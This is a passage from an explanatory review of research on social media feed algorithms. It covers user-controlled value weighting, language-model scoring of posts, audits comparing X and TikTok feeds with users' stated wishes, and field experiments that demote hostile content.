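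In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users: a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old "free thinker" or a 21-year-old conservative. They named the values that should guide this person's feed, then ranked 15 posts and removed any they didn't want. Afterwards, Kim and colleagues showed them the same posts ranked by the engagement each had received on Facebook.

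Participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants tended to rank posts with more engagement lower. This is probably partly because the researchers deliberately mixed posts from reliable sources with posts from conspiracy and partisan ones, which gave participants many posts they wanted to rank low. The two rankings would probably differ less in an ordinary feed with fewer such posts. The engagement ranking also used total reactions from all Facebook users, while a real platform predicts what each person will do.

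Participants talked mostly about balance between viewpoints and about accuracy, which 11 of the 20 mentioned. Nine wanted informative or educational posts, seven wanted relevant ones and five wanted entertainment. Some also avoided upsetting or inflammatory posts. When these values conflicted, participants often put accuracy ahead of entertainment. One hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to set the two parties against each other.

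Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves running a company, and one of them wanted to keep users on the website for as long as possible. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, so they ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. To get the feed they want by ranking posts by hand, users like these last two would need a reliability rating for each source.

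Choosing for a fictional user made it easier for participants to be candid, but it also meant they were judging what someone else ought to see, and some became protective. One left out a dark story, explaining, "I don't think they need to deal with something like this." The same people might be less strict with their own feeds.

Balance also raises a technical problem, because a system that scores posts one at a time can't detect it. One participant put Fox News and CNN posts next to each other so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content, but neither post is balanced by itself. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that platforms should apply some values to the feed as a whole.

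### A library of 78 values

Schwartz's 19 values leave out accuracy, humour and other qualities that users ask for. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for X with a much longer list. They collected 145 values from six earlier frameworks, three from psychology and three from research on social media and recommender systems. They cut the list to 78 by removing values that a single post can't express, such as control over the recommender and diversity of content, and merging values that tended to appear in the same posts. Because diversity of content was removed, users couldn't ask for balance, which had mattered a lot to Kim and colleagues' participants.

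Alexandria collects about 70 posts from the user's For You feed, and the language model GPT-4o-mini scores each from 0 to 2 on the values the user has chosen. The extension then multiplies, adds and sorts as before, which takes five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, the model agreed with human raters 81.2 per cent of the time about whether a value was present. Its average error was 0.45 points, compared with 0.61 for a single human rater.

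Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 users, who tried one framework and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, but they were comparing two versions of the tool, so this isn't evidence that they preferred either to X's own feed. Some also said using the tool made them notice values in their feeds that they hadn't thought about before.

In a larger experiment, 257 people spent ten minutes adjusting their X feeds. Forty-four could choose from all 78 values, and the rest could choose only from those in one of the six frameworks. Sixteen values had average weights significantly different from zero in both groups. Of these, people with all 78 values gave cheerful posts an average weight of 0.47, useful ones 0.38, accurate ones 0.28, and spam, reposts and bots −0.33. About 72 per cent of them also gave more weight to knowledge and informativeness, though this was one of five values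 that the tool suggested at the start.

The weight people gave a value also depended on which other values were on the list. Equality had an average weight of 0.50 when people had only the framework it came from, and 0.07 when they had the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people replaced it with more precise values, such as tolerance or compassion. Haste is another possible explanation. People with the full library set weights for 38 values each, about half of the total, in ten minutes that included waiting for the feed to reload, so they had little time to think about each one.

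If a longer menu can make equality seem so much less important, a platform shouldn't treat the measured weights as fixed facts about its users. It would be safer to start with those weights and let people correct them after seeing the feed.

User control may also fail to deliver the values that matter most to other people. In the full library, 43 per cent of people asked for less collectivism and 41 per cent for less adherence to norms, although they also wanted more compassion and honesty. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that users could shut out values they dislike, and suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from the range most people choose. That would protect variety but override some users' choices.

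### Asking for a feed in plain language

Users who know what they want can describe it more easily than they can set 78 weights. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds for its users. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives the example of someone who wants funny dog posts and Arsenal news, but nothing distressing or political.

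A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of instructions, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits. Posts that the user would "strongly prefer" score 8 to 10, and posts to "show less often" score 1 or 2. Posts to "never show" score 0, and the system removes them. The user also chooses how to balance relevance, recency and popularity in the final order.

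Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Seven people checked posts from 14 of the feeds against the instructions and rated 70 per cent as relevant, 16 per cent as irrelevant and 7 per cent as posts that Bonsai should have excluded.

Some participants enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without worrying that the algorithm would show them similar posts. They could again use a like simply to communicate with a friend. This could help the adolescents who press like out of politeness. One participant also liked seeing researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics, which blocking accounts can't do.

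But not every participant could put their wishes into words. One participant tried to describe their own sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another felt uneasy about writing down which news to leave out, although any feed leaves some out. Several wanted to teach the system with example posts as well as descriptions. Others thought they already had good control over their ordinary feeds through likes and "not interested" buttons.

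The effort also put some people off. Of the 15 participants, four worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five made small changes and then stopped. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either gave up on it or had more success with a new one. All but one were academics, and some had used feed-building tools before, so other people might well have less patience. El Malki and colleagues recommend combining what users say they want with what the system learns from their behaviour.

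Bluesky has since started work on a similar tool, an assistant called Attie that builds feeds from plain-language requests. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in April that Attie was in a closed test.

A ready-made feed with a few adjustable settings takes less effort than building one. MySky, another feed on Bluesky, comes from Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). It scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is, weighting the two equally unless the user changes the balance. An angry post can still count as constructive if the conflict helps people relate to one another across a difference (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*).

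By September 2026, MySky had over 60,000 users a day, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. That is far more people than took part in any of the experiments, and it shows that a feed with a value built into it can attract people outside a paid study. But these users chose to try it, and the total doesn't show how many changed the settings or how long they stayed.

### Why safety may work better as a filter

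All these systems rely mainly on adding up scores, which suits values that people are willing to trade off against each other. The student may be happy with a slightly less educational post if it is much funnier, but she probably wouldn't accept a dangerous post because it was funny.

A weighted sum allows that exchange. Another diet video might have a cheerful presenter, a few correct facts about nutrition and a topic the student often watches, so it scores 3 for wellbeing, 2 for education and 6 for relevance. With her weekend weights it totals 10, behind only the friend's news. If the feed also scored danger from 0 to 6, with a weight of −1, the strongest penalty the sliders allow, a danger score of 5 would reduce the video's total to 5. That is still twice the political clip's total.

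A platform could use a much larger penalty, as X does for reports, which would move the video to the bottom of the list. With only 70 posts to rank, a student who keeps scrolling will still reach it. If most of the 70 are diet videos, some will appear near the top however large the penalty is, because there is little else to show. A filter, such as Bonsai's "never show" setting, removes the video before ranking begins, so neither its good qualities nor a shortage of other posts can bring it back.

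Filters make mistakes too, and those mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 posts are dangerous, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but also removes 5 per cent of harmless posts. It removes 18 dangerous posts and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of the posts the student loses are harmless. She may need some of them, such as advice on recovering from an eating disorder. With a penalty, she could still find those posts further down.

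Using both methods would reduce the damage. The platform could remove posts that the model scores 5 or 6 for danger and penalise those that score 3 or 4. Since language models are often wrong by about a point, the penalty would cover many borderline cases. A stricter cut-off would make sense for a 13-year-old than for an adult, because missing a dangerous post would do more harm. The student should also be able to see what the filter has removed, at least by category, so that she can tell when it is wrong.

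### Why wellbeing may work better as a limit on repetition

Repeated posts affected the young people in the UK interviews more than single posts did, but a war video gets the same wellbeing score whether it is the first or the fifth that a person sees.

Suppose that six posts have these totals before any adjustment for wellbeing: three war videos at 9, 8.8 and 8.6, the friend's news at 7, a physics explainer at 6 and a comedy clip at 5. Three rules would produce different feeds:

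| Rule | First four posts |
|---|---|
| Deduct 1 from each war video | War, war, war, friend's news |
| Deduct 5 from each war video | Friend's news, physics, comedy, war |
| Allow one war video in the first four posts | War, friend's news, physics, comedy |

A deduction lowers the scores of all three war videos by the same amount, so the student sees them in a row if it is small and after everything else if it is large. A deduction of 1.9 would put one war video first and the friend's news second, but the next set of posts would need a different number. The limit keeps the most important war video at the top and separates the others, whatever the scores are.

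Like balance between viewpoints, this rule applies to the feed as a whole. Platforms could apply it in the adjustments they already make after scoring posts. X lowers the score of repeated posts by the same author, and MySky's final step stops "an exhausting news cycle" from filling the feed. A wellbeing limit would use the same step, but it would have to account for what the student had seen earlier in the day. Otherwise, she could get past it by closing and reopening the app.

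The limit should apply only to themes that tend to become harmful through repetition. One Bonsai user wanted a feed of only college basketball, and a rule against repetition would have ruined it. Even distressing themes affect people differently. For example, someone who has lost a parent may find comfort in reading many posts in a row by others who have. The platform could start with a moderate limit and let users raise or lower it for each theme, perhaps giving younger users less freedom to raise it.

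None of these experiments compared a filter or a limit with an ordinary weight, so the case for filters and limits rests on how the formulas work and on what adolescents say about repetition. Researchers could test limits fairly simply by giving one group a penalty on distressing posts and another group a limit on how many appear close together. They could set both so that the groups saw the same total number of distressing posts, then ask people each evening how they felt. If the second group felt better, the spacing of the posts would be the likely reason.

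## Audits that compare real feeds with users' stated wishes

People who set value weights in the experiments could only reorder posts that X had already chosen for them. An audit can instead compare a user's feed with the posts it could have contained. Two audits have done this and also asked users what they want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with their general values. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 users of X, then called Twitter, about individual posts.

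### Measuring what X's algorithm adds

Epstein and colleagues recruited active X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions about Schwartz's 19 values and installed a browser extension that copied their For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

A language model trained on human ratings then scored the posts for each value, with an adjustment for how different people read them. The adjustment comes from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between two people's ratings of a post averaged only 0.20. The adjusted model's agreement with individual raters was 0.33, so it estimates a person's ratings better than a stranger's ratings would, but still only roughly.

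The researchers treated posts from followed accounts as the pool of available posts and checked which ones X promoted to the For You feed. If posts that express tradition are promoted more often than others, the algorithm amplifies tradition. Users choose whom to follow, so this comparison separates the effect of ranking from the effect of those choices.

| Group of values | Amplification | Examples of single values |
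|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.133 | Rule conformity 0.023, societal security 0.021, tradition 0.017 |
| Openness to change | 0.034 | |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 | |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 | Caring −0.012, dependability −0.009, universal concern −0.006 |

These are regression coefficients, so they give the direction and relative strength of each effect, not a percentage of posts. X amplified both conservation and openness to change, but it amplified conservation about four times as strongly, whereas critics have argued that engagement ranking mainly serves openness to change. Conservation can include more than posts about family and tradition. For example, an angry post demanding harsher criminal sentences could count as both rule conformity and societal security.

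X's choices also differ from what people asked for in the slider experiment, where they raised self-transcendence, which X demotes, far more than conservation.

### Whose values the feed favours

Epstein and colleagues ranked each participant's 19 values by importance and compared that order with the values in the posts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from followed accounts fitted participants' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X amplified among those posts had a slight negative correlation with participants' own, at −0.15.

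The figure can be negative even when most posts in the For You feed fit the reader's values. Suppose that 60 of 100 posts from accounts the student follows fit her values and 40 don't. If X picks 10 of the 60 and 8 of the 40, it favours the posts that don't fit, because it shows her 20 per cent of those and only about 17 per cent of the posts that do. But 10 of the 18 posts she sees fit her values.

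The average also combines very different results for the two parties, a correlation of −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study (the researchers fixed the analysis in advance), it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The finding that X's ranking works against users' values is therefore solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

Participants had noticed some of this. Democrats thought the algorithm fitted their values less well than Republicans thought it fitted theirs, but each group believed it leaned slightly towards its own values.

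### Do angry replies cause the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to a conflict within users' engagement. They recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to in the 24 hours after the extension copied their feeds, then compared the values in those posts with the participants' own.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
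| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People repost and like things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. In the theory of two selves, a repost is closer to the reflective self and an angry reply to the impulsive one. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but X weights them far more heavily than likes. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, and arguing with those may bring up still more.

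Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported part of this account. Bier said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in feeds, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier also said that a "15x boost" in July 2026 for predicted replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the August code, the boost adds 15 to the weight, which only quadruples it. The change could also have reduced ragebait simply by putting friends' posts above strangers' angry ones, whether or not users had been training their own feeds to provoke them.

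The direct evidence on replies is limited. Epstein and colleagues had value scores for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those acts were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 acts, divided between two parties.

A simpler explanation is that X's algorithm has the same bias for everyone. The study appears to compare each participant's values with a single list of amplification figures estimated across the whole sample. If so, the correlations differ only because participants' values differ.

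Suppose one user ranks the four groups of values in the order self-transcendence, openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement. A second user puts conservation first and keeps the others in the same order. According to the amplification figures, X's order is conservation, openness to change, self-enhancement, self-transcendence. The correlation with X's order is −0.4 for the first user and 0.4 for the second, although both have the same algorithm and neither has replied to anything.

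Conservatives generally rank conservation values higher than liberals do, so if all feeds leaned towards those values, that would produce a party gap like the one Epstein and colleagues found. Their data on the whole platform also fit this explanation, since the values in posts that drew the most likes, reposts and replies from all users were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts an earlier test with about 2 million Twitter users, which also found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

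Replies could still be part of the cause, because a predictor trained on everyone's arguments might promote the same provocative posts to all users. The data do not distinguish this process from each user training their own feed.

The order of events also makes it hard to tell whether replies shaped the feed. The researchers recorded replies after they had copied the feed, and people can reply only to what they see, so a feed that clashed with users' values would produce some clashing replies even if replies had no effect on it. But this can't fully explain the clashing replies, because participants' likes and reposts over the same 24 hours fitted their values well.

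Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap might reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts or a difference in how Democrats react, and declined to speculate further. Some popular accounts go beyond the evidence. In an article reprinted by Fast Company Middle East, the researchers call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but in this study that could apply only to replies, the rarest of the three kinds of engagement.

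If users train their own feeds by arguing in replies, the mismatch between feeds and stated wishes should be much larger for people who reply often than for people who never do. Researchers could check this fairly easily by estimating amplification separately for the two groups. X could run a better test by ignoring replies when it ranks posts for a random group of users.

### Asking about each post

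Milli and colleagues collected their data in February 2023, before X published its code or made the changes described above. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet, most importantly whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

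The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary.

| What readers reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63 times in 100. Readers would prefer to see more tweets like the ranked one about 52 times in 100, close to the 50 expected by chance. For political tweets, they would prefer the ranked one only about 45 times in 100.

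The ranked feed did slightly better overall despite doing worse on politics, probably because users liked its choices on other subjects. This is a weak result for an algorithm that learns from each user's behaviour, since the chronological feed is not based on predictions of what users like. Even so, people in Twitter's own tests spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

Tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 46 per cent in the ranked feed expressed such hostility, compared with 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. They also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the algorithm seems to have selected tweets that were more stirring in general. Milli and colleagues had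 expected the ranked feed to leave people happier but less angry, sad or anxious.

Readers' politics could affect whether they judged an author to be angry or hostile, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent compared with 43 per cent). If Democrats were already worse served than Republicans in 2023, as Epstein and colleagues found for 2024, a more typical sample might have rated the algorithm's political choices less harshly.

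### Ranking the same tweets by what users said

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. Each participant had judged about 20 different tweets. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulated feed was no better than Twitter's at improving readers' feelings about either side.

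One objection to ranking by stated preference is that it could create echo chambers, because people who ask for less anger may mean less anger directed at them. Twitter's algorithm slightly widened the range of political tweets that users saw. Tweets from the opposing political side made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11 per cent in the chronological one.

Users lose very little if the tweets they no longer see were insults from the other side, but they are worse informed if those tweets were its best arguments. The simulation can't show which would happen on a real platform, because its pool contained only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by engagement ranking. Civil posts from the other side may have been scarce in that pool. With 1,500 candidates, Twitter might have found some that users would welcome.

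The researchers avoided much of the problem with a small change to the simulation. When tweets were tied, they chose the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. Suppose the student answers "yes" to six tweets, "indifferent" to nine and "no" to five. Her feed contains the six she wants and four of the nine she doesn't mind, and the new rule affects only which four are chosen. This version greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side than Twitter's feed or the chronological one did. A platform could do the same with posts about which its users have no strong opinion.

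The effect may depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. One possible reason is that people are embarrassed by a racial or religious bias when they notice it but think a political one is justified.

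The simulation also had the advantage of using the user's answer about every tweet. A working platform could ask about only a tiny share of posts and would have to predict the rest. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the simulation provides no evidence on whether people would have enjoyed the feed or come back to it.

### General values and single posts as evidence

Epstein and colleagues found that the feed as a whole ran against users' values, while Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred it. Both findings can be right, because a list of 19 life values hardly captures whether a post matches someone's interest in football, guitar tuning or physics. A user asked about a guitar clip, however, will say that she wants more like it. The algorithm may choose subjects that interest users while still showing them posts that conflict with their values.

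The audits also examined different posts. Milli and colleagues took the first ten tweets in the ranked feed, including any from strangers. Epstein and colleagues measured amplification only among posts from followed accounts, which may be a minority of the feed. In July 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, reported that followed accounts supplied 37 per cent of the first 300 items, up from 27 per cent before X's change to favour friends. That is one user's feed, but it suggests that an audit of followed accounts could miss many posts, which might fit users' values better or worse than the posts it covers.

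The question about single posts is better evidence of whether users want what they see. Epstein and colleagues did not ask participants whether they wanted the amplified posts, and in the slider experiment personal values had predicted such wishes poorly.

Asking about general values has other strengths. Researchers can compare one questionnaire with thousands of posts, whereas participants grow tired of judging 20 tweets in a row. Questionnaire answers are also less affected by a passing mood. Answers about single posts can be hard to interpret, because someone who says "no" to more tweets like this one might be objecting to the subject, tone or author. If a platform misread the student's "no" to an angry clip about school funding, it might stop showing her news about schools.

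Both methods assume that people already know what they want. *Compass* (2026), which is about short-video feeds, argues instead that people work out their preferences through repeated reflection, and that fast, engaging feeds suppress opportunities for it. If so, a questionnaire or a rating records preferences that are still forming. An audit could ask again after a month to see how much the answers had changed.

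### Other platforms, video feeds and users under 18

X's results may not apply to TikTok, where users mostly watch videos from strangers and reply less. If angry replies cause the mismatch between X's feed and what its users say they want, a feed that relies mainly on viewing time might have a different mismatch. It could favour videos that people can't stop watching over videos they want to argue with.

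Most audits of video feeds have not compared recommendations with what users say they want. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube's recommendations favour videos with high engagement, much more strongly for Shorts, its short videos, than for long ones. Popular videos may also be the ones people want, but the audit could not test this because it had no users to ask.

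To audit what under-18s see, researchers usually create accounts with a false age and record what the platform shows them. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) did this in France, Italy and Sweden with accounts set to ages 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos. Some accounts only scrolled, while others scrolled, searched for harmful terms, then scrolled again.

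Harmful videos made up 35 to 56 per cent of search results. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, this was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate during ordinary scrolling. The increase was temporary, which suggests that a single search need not affect a feed for long. Searching also evened out the differences between age groups seen in France and Sweden, so a young person's account seems to offer little protection once its owner searches.

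The exact rates are less reliable. An AI model labelled a tenth of the videos, or roughly 300 for each combination of country and age. Its agreement with native speakers was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model applied the label "harmful" to 48.6 per cent of the videos that the 19-year-old Italian accounts scrolled through, which implies a broad definition of harm or many mistakes.

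*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) earlier found little difference between what youth and adult accounts saw, in preliminary results from over 7,000 videos. This fits the Irish students' complaint that feeds were not suited to their age.

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) came closer to real behaviour by combining a survey of 683 adolescents with simulated teenage accounts on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video platforms. It classed 6.11 per cent of 186,727 videos as potentially harmful to teenagers, and just over half of those as child sexual exploitation imagery. The 6 per cent figure can't be compared directly with the figure of nearly half for TikTok, because the studies defined and detected harm differently.

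Simulated accounts are useful for checking safety, because a platform should keep exploitation imagery out of a 13-year-old's feed whatever the 13-year-old clicks, but they can't show whether a feed fits its user's wishes, because simulated users have none. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), for example, draws on 396 simulated profiles of children and teenagers on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Simulated behaviour can also be unrealistic. The *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) literature review cites a campaign group's finding that TikTok showed simulated teenagers suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes. How often that happens to real teenagers depends on what they watch and skip.

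*When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an audit of a mobile news app, avoided this problem by using the app's records of real users. It compared users' stated interests with what the app showed them and what they clicked. The recommendations covered a wider range than the clicks, so users' choices accounted for some of the narrowing. Part of the difference arises because people click on fewer items than they see, but some mismatch remained after the researchers allowed for that.

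No published audit appears to have compared adolescents' real feeds on a video platform with their own ratings of each video. This would be harder than the work on X because browser extensions can't easily record what happens inside a phone app, and researchers would need parents' consent to see viewing that may be quite private.

### Changes over time

Platforms keep changing their feeds, so an audit may not describe the current one. Epstein and colleagues studied the ranking system that X used in 2024, before it introduced Grok-based ranking and the boost for friends' posts. The mismatch between the feed and users' stated wishes may have shrunk or grown since then.

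TikTok audits also date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and could not reproduce many of their findings. For example, earlier researchers had found that watching more than 75 per cent of a video made little further difference to later recommendations, but the new tests found that it did make a difference. They also confirmed that watching some videos for longer was enough to lead an account towards niche content, without any likes or follows.

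Effects on people are even harder to measure. Milli and colleagues asked how readers felt about the other political side immediately after each tweet. The experiment lasted only as long as a survey, so it can't show whether those feelings fade within the hour or build up over hundreds of sessions.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Users also tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Both processes affect the chronological feed that audits use for comparison.

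Suppose the accounts the student follows expressed anger in 20 per cent of their posts five years ago. They have since learned that anger gets attention, and now express it in 35 per cent. If 40 per cent of the posts in her ranked feed are angry, an audit will measure the algorithm's effect as 5 points. The full effect could be as large as 20 points, but comparing today's two feeds would not reveal the other 15.

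## Field experiments that change people's feeds for weeks

An audit compares two feeds at one moment. To find out whether people use a different feed less, like it more or feel better afterwards, researchers have to change the feed and wait. In a field experiment, they randomly assign some people to a new ranking and leave the others with the old one. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the ranking caused the difference.

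Most of these trials aimed to reduce political hostility, not to give users what they say they want. But the researchers usually measured engagement and asked people how they felt, so the trials provide outside evidence of what a platform loses by ranking for something other than engagement.

### Switching to a chronological feed

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

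Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The ranked feed therefore carried less misinformation than usual, which would have made the chronological feed look worse by comparison. This affects the findings on misinformation but is no reason to doubt that engagement fell.

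A later trial on X also tested the switch in the other direction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2023 without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Before the trial, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one, although about half of Americans tell pollsters they prefer chronological order. The researchers paid people to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the trial.

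Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one reported 0.14 standard deviations more engagement than those who stayed. About 82 per cent of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Given the margins of error, the two effects could both be about 0.1 in size, so these results don't establish that the algorithm matters more to people who are new to it.

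Switching the ranked feed on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing or on feelings about the two parties. But switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations, and switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching to a chronological feed. This may help explain why switching the algorithm off in 2020 had no visible political effect.

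### Turning down extreme and very frequent posters

Researchers can compare feeds of their own design on Bluesky. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial that William Brady and colleagues ran for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. They recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and assigned each to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters.

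The engagement feed showed people about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives an increase of 57.3 per cent after the election. If a quarter of the posts in the chronological feed were political, roughly the share on Bluesky as a whole, then about 39 in every 100 posts in the engagement feed would be political. The third feed contained less toxic and political content than the engagement feed, both before and after the election.

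Northwestern University and Kellogg Insight describe the third feed differently. The university says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, while Kellogg Insight says it showed fewer posts from certain accounts without assessing their content. If the feed demoted toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity shows only that the demotion worked. If it didn't, the result is more interesting because it means a platform could make feeds much less hostile without deciding which posts are acceptable.

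After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady concludes that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users "may be overstated".

However, this trial is weak evidence about what X or Facebook would lose. Its engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other two feeds, so it was easy for an alternative to match. Large companies' algorithms are probably harder to match because they have far more data and years of tuning behind them.

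### Demoting or hiding hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower change to X's ranked feed in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other side. If a post showed at least four of these signs, the extension moved it far down the feed.

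The trial lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. Of the 1,256 American adults who finished, 727 were in the experiment that demoted hostile posts, and about half of those were in a comparison group. The other 529 were in a parallel experiment that added hostile posts. Demotion cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91 per cent.

Participants answered short surveys in the feed about how they felt as they scrolled. On a scale from 0 to 100, demoting hostile posts lowered anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7, but didn't make people calmer or more excited. Adding hostile posts raised anger and sadness by similar amounts. When the researchers asked after the trial about emotions over the previous week, they found no significant difference, so the relief was probably brief. Demotion also made participants feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards supporters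 of the other party, on a 100-degree scale.

The effect on engagement is less certain. In the 2024 version of the study, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog reports that in the final version, published in *Science* in 2025, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. The Decoder also describes a slight loss of engagement. The researchers told participants to use X every day and paid them $20 for finishing, so the trial could not show whether people would have stopped visiting.

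An earlier extension hid toxic posts and comments altogether, and the loss of engagement was clearer. One of the researchers describes the trial in ProMarket. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube had the extension, and it hid toxic content for a randomly chosen group of them. It counted a post or comment as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Because this threshold is low, the extension hid many posts that most readers would have accepted.

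On Facebook, people in this group spent about 9 per cent less time a day, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The mix of subjects in people's feeds hardly changed, so engagement fell because toxicity was removed, rather than, for example, politics. People spent some of the saved time on other platforms such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

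People who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. But a less toxic feed may reduce toxic behaviour partly by making people use it less. In the experiment that *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) analyses, users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall and, to a lesser extent, because they became less likely to share toxic content.

### Whether people are better off without toxic posts

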